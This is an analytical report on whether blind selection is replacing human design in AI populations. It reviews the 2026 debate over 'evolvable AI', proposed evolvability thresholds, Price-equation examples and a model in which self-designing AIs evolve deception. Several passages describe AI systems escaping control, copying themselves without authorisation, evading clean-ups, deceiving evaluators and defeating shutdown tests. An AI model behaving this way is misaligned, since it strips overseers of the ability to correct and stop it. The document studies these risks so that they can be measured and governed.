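# Signs that selection is overtaking human design in AI populations

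## What selection and design mean for AI systems

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems exist in populations. A company trains a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text how to produce more, and replaces it with a revised model some months later. Other firms adapt the model to their own products, hobbyists combine it with its rivals, and users keep some of the resulting versions and drop the rest. A variant is one version of a model, agent, prompt or program that differs from others in the same population. In human design, people decide what a new variant should be like and build it that way. Selection is change in the population that happens because some variants leave more copies or last longer than others.

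The idea that machines might evolve dates back at least to 1863, when Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. He predicted that machines would one day dominate the world, as Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine*. Computer scientists later used selection to solve problems. A genetic algorithm, for instance, generates many candidate solutions, keeps the better ones, alters and recombines them, and repeats. More recently, Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that, because companies and militaries compete, natural selection, more than any developer's intentions, would determine the character of the most influential AI agents (AI systems that take actions through tools over many steps). Boudry and Friederich answered that people still control which systems get built and released, so AI resembles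 a domesticated species more than a wild one.

### Three conditions

The usual statement of what natural selection requires comes from a geneticist. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Variation: individuals differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
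3. Inheritance: parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to future generations.

Lewontin first described inheritance as a correlation in fitness between parents and offspring, and in 1978 he restated it as a resemblance in traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* compares the two versions. The later one is easier to apply to software.

If anyone may download a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that fix the model's behaviour), a hospital might retrain the model on medical notes and a games studio might retrain it on film dialogue. The two resulting models behave differently, which is variation. Both also keep many of the original model's tendencies, including mistakes, because they started from its parameters, and this is inheritance. If other hospitals then build on the medical version and nobody builds on the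 studio's, the two differ in fitness, which is how many copies or descendants a variant leaves compared with the others. A fitter variant is not necessarily a better one, since, as Hendrycks points out, a product is more likely to spread if it is useful or merely appears useful. He also notes that inheritance does not depend on literal copying, since developers who train a model from scratch still reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

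Lewontin didn't specify how traits are inherited, so culture would serve as well as genes. He also didn't specify why some members of a population reproduce more than others. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use and one divides faster, they undergo selection without competing for food. Because he left the cause open, a population still meets his conditions when people alone choose which members reproduce.

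A fitter trait does not always spread, even when the conditions are met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument to this effect by the philosopher Okasha, and a made-up case illustrates it. Suppose there are four models, two terse and two chatty. One terse model leaves six descendants, but everyone who adapts it retrains it to chat. The other terse model leaves two descendants, both terse. Each chatty model leaves two chatty descendants. Terse models have left more descendants on average (four against two), and their offspring are terser on average than those of chatty models. Yet the terse share of the population has dropped from one half to one sixth. Terseness would spread only if the models with many descendants were also the ones whose descendants stayed terse. The Price equation is an identity that covers the general case by splitting the change in a trait's average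 into the effect of unequal copying and the effect of change between parent and offspring. Download counts alone are therefore not enough to predict how a population of models will change.

The speed of reproduction also matters. Godfrey-Smith, in an example the encyclopedia cites, imagined two variants with the same average number of offspring, one of which reproduces twice as fast. The population still evolves. Similarly, a model family with a short release cycle could spread faster than one with a long cycle, even if versions in both families had the same average number of successors.

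### How a breeder designs

Selection can be a means of design. A breeder who wants pigeons with longer beaks has to wait for a chick whose beak is slightly longer than the rest, breed from it, and repeat this for many generations. Darwin described domestication the same way in *Origin of Species*. People select among variations they did not produce, and so accumulate changes in the direction they want. He chose the term "natural selection" to mark its relation to human selection, which his readers already knew.

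Darwin also saw that people can select without meaning to. An owner who keeps his most useful dogs, with no thought of improving the breed, changes the breed anyway. Subscribers who stay with the chatbot they enjoy and cancel the other select in much the same way.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich distinguish two levels at which intelligent design can work in technology. Engineers can direct the variation, as aircraft designers do when they use aerodynamics to decide which wings are worth trying. People can also guide the selection. Boudry and Friederich think this matters more, because a selector with a purpose determines what a population becomes even when the variation is random. For example, dog breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds became meek. This process involved variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, yet it produced nearly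 the opposite of the ruthless creature that people tend to associate with natural selection.

Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection, arguing that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference does not affect whether a population meets Lewontin's three conditions, but they think it matters for predicting traits, and on this narrower point they seem right. Spaniels and wolves both meet the conditions, so knowing that a population meets them is not enough to predict which of the two it will resemble.

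Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" AI systems are not necessarily safe. People can select for dangerous traits, as some breeders did with fighting dogs, and an army that selected AI systems for lethality would be domesticating them in Boudry and Friederich's sense. People can also control which variants reproduce and still get traits that nobody wanted. Breeders worked for millennia without knowing the molecular basis of inheritance, and they occasionally produced poisonous potato varieties.

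### Two questions, four combinations

Who makes the variants is therefore a separate question from who or what decides which of them get copied. The table combines the two questions, using a classification made for this report rather than a standard one.

| | People select | Markets, users or an open environment select |
|---|---|---|
| **People make the variants** | A company develops GPT-5 and decides to release it as the successor to GPT-4 | Several companies offer chatbots, and subscribers' choices settle which product lines continue |
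| **AI makes the variants** | Software rewrites a model's instructions many times over, and people set the score that decides which versions survive | Programs copy themselves from machine to machine with changes, and the versions that persist become common |

In the bottom right-hand cell, "select" is a figure of speech, because nobody chooses which programs get machines to run on and which do not. Self-copying alone would not be enough to place a program in this cell. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection because the viruses replicate without any source of variation.

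The market cell is the hardest to interpret. People make every individual choice in it, but no one sets the standard for the population as a whole. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where better software won. Users moved from Internet Explorer to Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on Chrome's underlying technology. He also mentions the companies that copied TikTok and pushed addictive short clips onto their own users. The trait that spread there was good for the product but doubtful for the people using it. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation grew much safer under fierce competition because passengers, regulators and courts all punished crashes. Markets have produced both kinds of result. Their effect on AI systems depends on what the law penalizes and what buyers can see, and buyers can detect a crash more easily than a flattering answer.

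The table does not cover the possibility that AI systems might both make the variants and choose among them, with foresight and by their own criteria. Boudry and Friederich argue that such a process would be no blinder than selection by human breeders, though people would have lost control of it. Human design can therefore give way to either blind selection or design by AI, and evidence that people are deciding less does not show which is happening.

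### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels named the two ends of this range in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026; abstract reprinted by The Living Library). In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control copying. In an ecosystem scenario, systems succeed by spreading and persisting in an open environment, and human control erodes. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry matched this distinction to the one he and Friederich had drawn between domestication and blind evolution. They say a population has "gone feral" when its reproduction escapes human control.

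Both camps, then, define the difference by who controls reproduction, regardless of how clever the systems are or how much of the engineering AI does. Even if software wrote every candidate model in a laboratory, people would still be acting as breeders if they decided which candidates to keep and could enforce the decision.

The line between wild and domesticated organisms is not sharp. House cats live with people but mostly choose their own mates, so biologists often call their domestication incomplete. Domesticated organisms can also return to living without human care, and *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, documents cases of this.

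Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI breeders are in a weaker position than livestock breeders. Farmers selected for traits such as milk or wool, which left their control over the herd intact. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive them or escape, according to a HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research press release, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The release also warns more generally that imperfect control over reproduction most strongly favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or dominance-seeking, which would put those traits at a disadvantage. However, developers can only act on signs they can detect. The two sides also disagree about how near an ecosystem scenario is, and in *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and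 Szathmáry (2026) want regulation before anyone can be sure.

### What an indicator has to do

Following a population over time means following its lineages, which are chains of variants, each copied from, modified from or trained on an earlier one. AI lineages are more tangled than animal ones because a single variant may have several parents of different kinds. For example, a hobbyist can merge the parameters of two models, and a company can adopt a competitor's technique without using the competitor's model.

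Some lineages have an accountable developer, an identifiable person or organisation that answers for a system and can change or stop it. A company that runs a model only on its own servers is an accountable developer because it can quickly withdraw the model. Once other people have downloaded the parameters, the company can no longer recall every copy, and whether anyone else answers for the model's descendants depends on who adapted them.

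In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a published letter about the April paper, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful, but expect it to remain hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They want regulators to ask whether a system can become a lineage, as well as how capable it is.

A measurement that could warn of a shift from one scenario to the other must meet three requirements. First, it must change before the shift is complete. A count of self-copying programs loose on the internet does not meet this requirement, because it could stay near zero until people had already lost control. Second, somebody must have the access and records needed to take the measurement. Third, the result must differ between the two scenarios. The number of new models released each month is easy to collect, but it would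 rise under busy breeders as well as in an open ecosystem, so a rise would not distinguish them.

Four candidate signs come closer to showing that selection is overtaking design. The first is the share of decisions about what to train, how to train it and what to release that people have handed over to AI. The second is the amount of computing power that agents direct, which affects copying because a program needs processors to run on before it can multiply. The third is the presence of lineages without an accountable developer, which are chains of variants that nobody answerable can alter or withdraw, though people may still be choosing among them. The fourth is unchosen traits, meaning lasting behaviours that a developer neither asked for nor knowingly accepted. These are signs that something besides intention has shaped a model, but a training mistake can produce them as readily as selection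 can.

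## The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI and the call for thresholds

The dispute began with a disagreement about how much human choice matters when the people choosing face competition. In an appendix to his 2023 paper, Hendrycks argued that people under competitive pressure mostly select the AI systems that keep them in business, which may not be the ones they would prefer. On that view, he wrote, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. He described how this might happen inside a company. Staff check an AI system's output carefully at first. After months without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money, and later it replaces detailed instructions with open-ended ones because the results are just as good. The company gives up control without anyone ever deciding to do so. Hendrycks therefore treats automation as an indicator that selection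 favours AI systems over people.

Boudry and Friederich replied that Hendrycks had switched between two meanings of natural selection. His definition is broad enough to include breeding, but his prediction of selfish AI depends on selection being blind. They borrowed a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which populations are more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how faithfully parents are copied, how often traits pass between contemporaries, and how far intelligent agents direct the process. AI development is only marginally Darwinian on the last two, because companies borrow freely from each other and GPT-5 did not emerge from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

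Hendrycks's label is too broad, since it would apply equally to the competition that made aviation safer. But his story about the disappearing checks does not depend on the label. A company could use its own records to find out whether its staff review a smaller share of AI decisions each year.

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry used the term "evolvable AI", in a paper of that name, for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They argued that such systems might become dangerous well before they matched human intelligence. In its account of the paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

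Müller and colleagues also drew on experiments with digital organisms. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, summarises one of these, Tierra, which Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and Ray set no goal for them. Parasites appeared that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve faster than this because it does not have to wait for random mutations. A system could write what it has learned into the version it passes on, or reuse code that others have published. But they accepted that no known agent could fully replicate itself, that people still provided the maintenance,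 and that experiments in open-ended self-improvement remained inside sandboxes, closed environments for running untrusted software.

### Many breeders or an ecology

Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control over copying. Anyone can download a model with public parameters and change it cheaply, and users, hobbyists and competitors then influence which versions spread. In a passage that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". They add that selection acts at several stages of a system's life. A developer may select for docility, but the traits it bred out can return if a platform built on the model favours whatever holds users' attention, or if criminals favour skill at attack.

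Boudry answers that domestication has usually had many breeders. Thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties with no common plan, often without meaning to. He argues that a firm that selects a chatbot for its addictiveness is breeding for profit, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes, and that neither process is blind. He finds the number of breeders reassuring because people who want different things will breed for different traits, as dog breeders did, which makes it less likely that every AI system will converge on the same dangerous character.

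By the definition both sides share, Boudry's argument is stronger. As long as a person has to decide to make each copy, adding more people only adds more breeders. But his reassurance assumes that the breeders want different things. A law firm and a games studio may want different prose from a model, yet both may prefer the version that needs less supervision. If thousands of independent selectors share a preference, the population can move in a direction none of them intended, and Boudry and Friederich accept that markets can have such results. Detecting this would require comparing lineages that different people keep for different purposes, not just counting the selectors. If a trait became more common in most of these lineages, and they had not all inherited it from a shared ancestor or copied it from each other, that would suggest a common pressure.

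They disagree on the same question about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of agents that rewrite their own code. Müller and colleagues see it as moving towards an ecosystem, while Boudry points out that people set the benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce.

### Whether selecting for ability erodes control

Boudry uses chess to answer the worry that breeding AI for cognitive ability will weaken human control. Programmers have selected chess programs for skill for decades, and the programs now far outplay grandmasters but are no harder to control. He concludes that a desire for self-preservation does not come with ability; either somebody has to program it or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

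Chess shows that a system can gain skill without becoming less controllable, but it is a poor guide to general agents because no chess move affects the computer the program runs on. As an agent gets better at writing software and managing cloud servers, it improves at the skills it would need to copy itself or get around a restriction, whether or not it has any drive to do so. Better evidence would come from comparing how reliably people can stop and correct successive versions of such agents.

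In their July reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues shifted the argument from drives to testing. They wrote that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, as breeders judge an animal by its visible traits, and that behavioural tests are bad at finding rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million uses. Ten thousand test runs would have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, but if people then used the model ten million times a day, they could expect about ten disasters daily.

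In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this carries some risk, but notes that all breeders worked this way until recently. That precedent is less comforting for AI, because a defect in a model is present in every copy, whereas a rare defect in one puppy affects one household.

The two sides disagree most about deception. Boudry thinks that apparent deceit in language models is mostly a talent for continuing a story, so that a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say. In biology, a deceiver benefits from sending a false signal, as a moth does when its wing markings fool a predator. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no such stake, because its propagation does not depend on whether it fools anyone. Müller and colleagues answer that deception gives a system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training.

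Boudry also says that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that a model's propagation does not depend at all on deceiving people. If developers correct the deceptive models they catch, the ones they miss are more likely to pass on their behaviour. That pressure favours honesty when detection is good but could favour concealment when it is poor. Measuring how often developers miss deception, and not only counting the cases they catch, would therefore help to settle the question.

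### Whether containment breeds evasion

Boudry accepts the comparison between imperfect control and antibiotics, and he agrees that people would struggle to eliminate AI systems that were already reproducing on their own.

Evasion could spread quickly. Suppose that a million copies of a program are loose, and one in a thousand has a trait that helps it hide. A clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, so evasive copies make up about 5% of the survivors. If both kinds then multiply at the same rate and pass on their traits, a second identical clean-up raises the evasive share to about 71%.

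The analogy holds only if the survivors multiply between clean-ups and their descendants inherit the trait. A program that cannot copy itself does neither, so containment does not start this process in a population that people still breed. Selection for evasion also does not guarantee that the population survives. The evasive copies in the example lose half their number in every clean-up, so they die out unless they at least double in between. Imperfect control can therefore succeed if it removes copies faster than they multiply. People eradicated smallpox, although Boudry notes that it is the only infectious disease they have managed to eradicate.

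He expects a long arms race if some systems escape. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without a truly catastrophic result, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He thinks docile AI systems would help to track down the feral ones. But as he and Friederich had noted, most computer viruses have no source of variation, so their record is weak evidence about agents that could work out why the last clean-up caught them and adapt.

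### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the April paper. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but called the April paper's assessment of how close it was "overstated".

Müller and colleagues answered on 2 July with the precautionary principle. Under that principle, as set out in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argued that because some experts consider the collapse of society possible, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They also pointed out that they and Hendrycks had reached the same "intuition" from different fields.

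In response, Boudry listed cases in which precaution had done harm. Opposition to nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuel, which killed people through air pollution, and several governments suspended a COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots that the disease caused far more often. He accepts a narrower principle against catastrophic and irreversible risks. The Rio text refers to "cost-effective" measures, so someone must still weigh what a measure costs, and the text supports cheap steps such as record-keeping much more readily than a halt to development. Müller and colleagues' rule of planning for the worst outcome goes further than the declaration they cite.

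On timing, Müller and colleagues cited a 2025 preprint by Pan and colleagues as evidence that AI systems had replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and a 2026 preprint in which models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the machines that hosted them. These findings seem to go beyond the April paper's statement that no known agent could fully self-replicate. The two may be compatible, since the April paper also listed self-maintenance as a threshold that AI had not crossed, and a system can make a copy without being able to keep it running. Müller and colleagues acknowledged that the copying was not yet a product of evolution, but argued that it would allow evolution to begin.

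### What each side would accept as evidence

According to Boudry and Friederich, in a Darwinian case of AI deception, selfishness and dominance-seeking would build up gradually over many generations, and developers would fail to select against them at any stage. Boudry adds that deception would have to be heritable and help deceptive agents outcompete honest ones in the environment where selection takes place. Someone with records of parentage and behavioural tests from each generation could check all of this. But the evidence would come late, because if many generations had grown steadily more deceptive despite their developers' efforts, control would already have failed.

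Boudry does cite evidence that could change sooner. The writer Will Rinehart observed that newer models score better on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, and Boudry takes this as a sign of domestication. Falling scores over a run of releases would presumably count against his view. Rising scores would support it only if developers had not trained their models on the tests.

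Müller and colleagues require much less. They consider a system a concern if it can copy itself with heritable variation, even if nobody has seen such copies spread. That standard gives earlier warning, but a laboratory demonstration does not show that copies would survive outside the laboratory. It is also unclear what would reassure them, because the research centre's press release calls for human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", and no audit could establish that. Hendrycks is more specific. He says that anyone who considers natural selection negligible must argue either that it will not occur or that it will be weak, and that the second argument requires showing that AI systems adapt slowly, that there are few different agents and that they compete little. He gives no figures, but people could measure all three.

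Both sides treat copying without human supervision as the dividing line, and Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. Records of who approved each copy would therefore matter to both sides, and could reveal a change long before anyone could show that deception had evolved.

### Rana and Singh's five properties

On 10 July the same journal published the letter by Rana and Singh, which tries to turn the distinction between breeder and ecosystem into something an auditor could apply. They say that current rules concentrate on a system's intended use, capability, transparency, oversight and security. These checks remain necessary, but they do not identify the point at which a static system becomes a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection. Rana and Singh would add an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks for a working evolutionary loop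 in the agent and the software around it. It would cover at least five properties:

1. Replication: the system can create copies or new instances of itself autonomously.
2. Heritable persistence: prompts, memories, tools, code, policies or adapters (small sets of added parameters that modify a model) carry over to later versions.
3. Variation: the system can change through rewriting, further training, merging, making new tools or modifying itself.
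4. Selection pressure: rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, sales, survival or evasion affect which versions continue.
5. Access to an environment: the system can act through browsers, command lines, cloud services, robots or an institution's workflows.

Rana and Singh's example is Continual Harness, a 2026 project in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and subordinate agents during one continuous run. It can combine these revisions with updates to the underlying model, without resetting the environment. As they describe it, the agent clearly has variation and persistence. They do not say that it makes independent copies of itself, so it could improve for a long time without becoming a population.

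An assessor could already measure much of this. Access is the easiest to measure, because an operator can list an agent's tools and permissions. The operator's logs could also show how many instances the agent started, how many changes it made to its own instructions, and which of those changes carried over to the next version. Selection pressure is harder to measure. A developer can document its benchmarks and training rewards, but to establish selection by sales or evasion, an assessor would need data on which variants people or programs copied, and some reason to think that a particular trait led to the copying.

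Rana and Singh do not say how much of each property is too much, or whether a system must have all five. The properties also do not distinguish selection by people from selection by the environment. An automated search inside a company's laboratory could have all five while the company's staff decide which versions survive. The assessment measures whether a system could evolve, so finding out who controls that evolution takes further evidence.

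### Lineage records and release thresholds

Part of that evidence would come from lineage records, which Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep for system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, model merges, deployment configurations and reward models (models that score another model's output during training). This builds on Müller and colleagues' proposal to treat model variants as genetic material. The records would include changes that a list of official releases misses, since an agent can acquire a lasting new behavior through its memory while its model stays the same.

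They would then tie release decisions to six thresholds. The table's left column lists them, and the other two show what an auditor could count today and what someone would still have to decide.

| Proposed threshold | What an auditor could count | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous acquisition of cloud resources | Accounts or servers an agent obtained without human approval | Whether renting servers within an approved budget counts |
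| No unsupervised self-deployment | Deployments with no recorded human approval | How closely the approver has to look |
| Signed and revocable agent variants | Share of running variants with a valid digital signature; time needed to withdraw one | The lowest acceptable share and the longest acceptable delay |
| Sandboxed execution | Escapes during a fixed number of test attacks | How strong the attacks should be, and what the sandbox may connect to |
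| Independent logging of high-risk tool calls | Share of those calls that appear in an outside party's log | Which calls are high-risk, and who is independent |
| Shutdown tests fixed in advance | Share of trials in which the system stops when told to | The pass mark, and how unfamiliar the test conditions should be |

The first two are bans with an implied limit of zero, so an auditor could apply them now if the operator keeps honest records and both sides agree on what counts as human approval. The other four are requirements without numbers. They could become thresholds once a regulator chose the values, but at present two auditors could disagree about whether the same system passes.

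The requirement for revocable variants could have the largest consequences. If revoking a variant means disabling every copy, no developer could comply after releasing a model's parameters for download. If it only means that cloud providers and websites stop accepting the variant's signature, open release could continue, but the rule would work only if those services also refused unsigned agents.

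Müller and colleagues' objection about rare failures applies to the shutdown tests. Rana and Singh want the tests to verify corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction and shutdown, under conditions that differ from those of its training. If a system stops in all of 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials, and only if the system did not behave differently when it recognised a test.

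## Separating selection from design with the Price equation

Suppose that chatbots flatter their users more this year than last. Perhaps the chatbots that flattered most left the most descendants, or perhaps developers changed the descendants so that they flatter more than their parents did. The Price equation, named after a former Manhattan Project chemist who took up evolutionary theory, measures both effects. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

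$$\Delta\bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w,z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

- $z$ is a variant's value for some trait, such as the percentage of its replies that flatter the user. The bar marks an average, so $\Delta\bar z$ is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next.
- $w$ is a variant's relative fitness, meaning its number of descendants divided by the average number.
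- $\Delta z$ is the difference between a variant and the average of its own descendants.
- $\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)$, the selection term, is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more descendants.
- $\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$, the transmission term, is the average difference between parents and offspring, with each parent counted in proportion to its descendants.

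Flattery is a real problem, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, but the numbers in this example are invented. Three variants have equal shares of a population.

| Replies that flatter | Descendants | Relative fitness ($w$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 2 | 1.5 |

The variants flatter in 20% of replies on average. Multiplying each variant's flattery rate by its relative fitness gives 7.5, 15 and 45, which average 22.5. Subtracting the original 20 gives a selection term of 2.5 percentage points. If the descendants behave exactly like their parents, the transmission term is zero and the new average is 22.5%, which is also the plain average of the four descendants' rates (10, 20, 30 and 30).

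If retraining lowers flattery by 4 points in every descendant, the average falls to 18.5%, and a chart would show flattery declining even though the variant that flattered most was still the one that spread. If retraining lowers it by only 1 point, the average rises to 21.5%. The selection term is 2.5 points in both cases.

Retraining may also be uneven. If developers take 4 points off each of the two descendants of the worst flatterer and leave the others alone, the transmission term is −2, because that variant supplies half of the next generation. The average then rises by half a point. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* divides the same half-point differently. It pairs fitness with the offspring's trait instead of the parent's, which gives a selection term of about 1.8 and a transmission term of about −1.3. Two auditors could therefore publish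 different figures for selection from the same data, unless they agreed beforehand on a version of the equation.

A trend alone can be misleading. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the generation before. In one scenario, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, they chose teachers at random, but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, they preferred teachers with complex songs, but forgot so much that the songs became simpler anyway. The graphs of average complexity look almost the same for all three scenarios, although selection favoured complexity in the third.

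The equation follows from definitions alone, so it holds for any population but can't be used by itself to predict the next generation. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to know. The equation defines selection, but using it still requires counting the descendants and testing how they behave.

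### Why the split is not yet an indicator

The selection and transmission terms do not correspond to evolution and human design, respectively. For example, a manager might read some transcripts, like the most flattering variant and order a second version of it, or a script might duplicate whichever variant keeps users talking longest, with nobody looking at the result. The selection term is 2.5 in both cases, even though a person chose the flattering variant in the first.

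The transmission term also mixes different kinds of causes. It includes the effects of a developer retraining a model to reduce flattery, an engineer mislabeling a data file, and an agent rewriting the training data. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, which applies the equation to online communities, labels this part of the change "stochastic forces". On Gardner's account, that label is wrong because transmission covers everything except changes in frequency, including changes that people make on purpose.

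Biologists can often ignore the transmission term in the Price equation. As Nettle explains, cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are random with respect to their usefulness, so the differences between parents and offspring usually average out to about zero. When people pass things on, however, they change them in consistent directions. In some experiments, each participant retells a story or repeats a pattern to the next, so every version has exactly one descendant and selection is ruled out. Orderly features such as grammatical regularity still appear. Most AI engineering is similar, since developers intend a new model to differ from the old one.

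Both terms are sums, however, so an analyst with better records could divide them further. Suppose a person approves one successor for each of the three variants, and an automated rule creates the extra copy of the most flattering variant. The approvals favour no variant, so they add nothing to the selection term, and the rule accounts for all 2.5 points. Similarly, a 4-point drop in transmission might combine a deliberate 6-point cut with a 2-point rise from AI-written training data that nobody checked for flattery.

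| Term | Source of the change | Record that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | People copied a variant for the trait | A dated decision that gives the trait as a reason |
| Selection | People copied it for some other reason | The scores and costs that the decision-makers saw |
| Selection | A rule or an AI system chose it | The rule, a log of what it copied, and the name of anyone who could have refused |
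| Transmission | Developers changed the trait on purpose | A training plan, written in advance, with a target for the trait |
| Transmission | A change had an unplanned side effect | Tests of the trait before and after each change |
| Transmission | An AI system made the change | A log of who or what wrote the code and data, and who reviewed them |

Authorship and intention need separate entries, because an AI system can make exactly the change that its developer asked for.

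Even complete records would not settle what caused the change. Frank (2026) shows in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that the Price equation is a form of the product rule from calculus. He argues that the split is pure algebra and has a causal meaning only when the analyst states what to hold fixed. The flattering variant may have spread because it was cheap to run rather than because it flattered users, and the selection term would be 2.5 either way. A company could check by randomly assigning users to two variants that differ only in how much they flatter. To measure the effect of the AI-written data, it could train the same parent model with and without that data. Outsiders can rarely run either experiment.

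Using the equation also requires identifying each model's parents. Nettle quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all. An analyst can treat a merger of two models as having two parents and give each half the credit. But there is no obvious way to divide the credit for a model trained on text from a dozen rivals. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, shows only the parentage that uploaders chose to declare.

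### Harris's model of AI that designs its successors

The Price equation describes a change that has already happened. Predicting where many generations of AI-designed AI might lead requires further assumptions, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) provides one set. In its model, AI systems design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each system gets for its descendants. People therefore control selection and AI controls transmission, which reverses the usual arrangement in which a company designs a product and the market determines its success.

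Harris arranges all possible programs on an endlessly branching tree. Program $m$ has a probability $Q_{nm}$ of designing program $n$ as its successor, and its fitness $f_m$ is the computing power that people allot to its descendants. In each generation, the model multiplies each program's population by its fitness and divides the result among its successors. The tree's branches never rejoin. Genetic mutations are small and roughly reversible, but Harris expects a redesigned AI could have little in common with its parent after one generation.

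Fitness does not necessarily rise in this model. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, people have nothing better to fund, and average fitness can fall towards zero.

Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average growth factor per generation of everything descended from a program. If $Z_n(s)$ is the size of program $n$'s lineage after $s$ generations, the exponent is

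$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

when that limit exists. Suppose that one lineage quadruples in every odd generation and stays level in every even one, while a rival grows by a factor of 2.5 each time. The first lineage leads at the start, by 4 to 2.5. But its exponent is only 2, and after ten generations the rival is more than nine times as large. A count of immediate descendants would have picked the wrong winner.

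Harris adds a condition called η-locking to guarantee that fitness improves. Every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only makes more copies of itself. Similarly, a laboratory that keeps its best old model running beside the experimental ones still has that model if a redesign fails. If fitness also has an upper limit, the average converges on the highest reachable value. Under a weaker condition, where each program has a fixed chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, the average can oscillate forever.

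To apply this to deception, Harris gives each program a level of real capability and a level of skill at deceiving human evaluators, lets the two change independently, and defines fitness as their sum. If capability can add at most 10 units of computing power and deception at most 3, only a program that maximizes both gets 13. With locking and bounded fitness, the population approaches that maximum, so deception rises toward the level that adds the most to fitness.

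People control the funding throughout, which makes this a breeder scenario, yet deception still evolves. This is a problem for the view that domestication is reassuring. But the result assumes that deception is rewarded, which again depends on how often people catch it. A developer could test the assumption by taking answers that later proved false and checking whether evaluators had scored them above honest ones.

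Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgment. He concedes that programs might still learn to exploit flaws in the tasks, but says that nothing would specifically reward them for fooling people. The drawback for anyone tracking human control is that people would no longer make the individual decisions and would only choose the tasks.

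The model's programs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people do, and its people do not change their funding rules when they discover a deception. The tree cannot represent merged models or borrowed code, both of which are common. Capability and deception are probably not independent, since a more capable system ought to be better at deceiving. The convergence result does not specify how many generations convergence takes, and it fails if fitness has no upper limit, in which case large numbers of unfit programs can keep reappearing. Even a population at maximum fitness could include a rare program that does enormous harm. Harris calls the model a first attempt and does not test it against data from real AI systems.

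### Ruling out chance

The selection term also includes the effects of chance. If each of the four descendants in the flattery example had a randomly chosen parent, the average would still have risen by 2.5 points or more about 38% of the time. With 300 variants, a hundred at each level of flattery, and 400 descendants, a rise of that size would almost never happen by chance. That calculation assumes that the choices are independent, but hundreds of developers can choose the same model because they followed the same popular tutorial.

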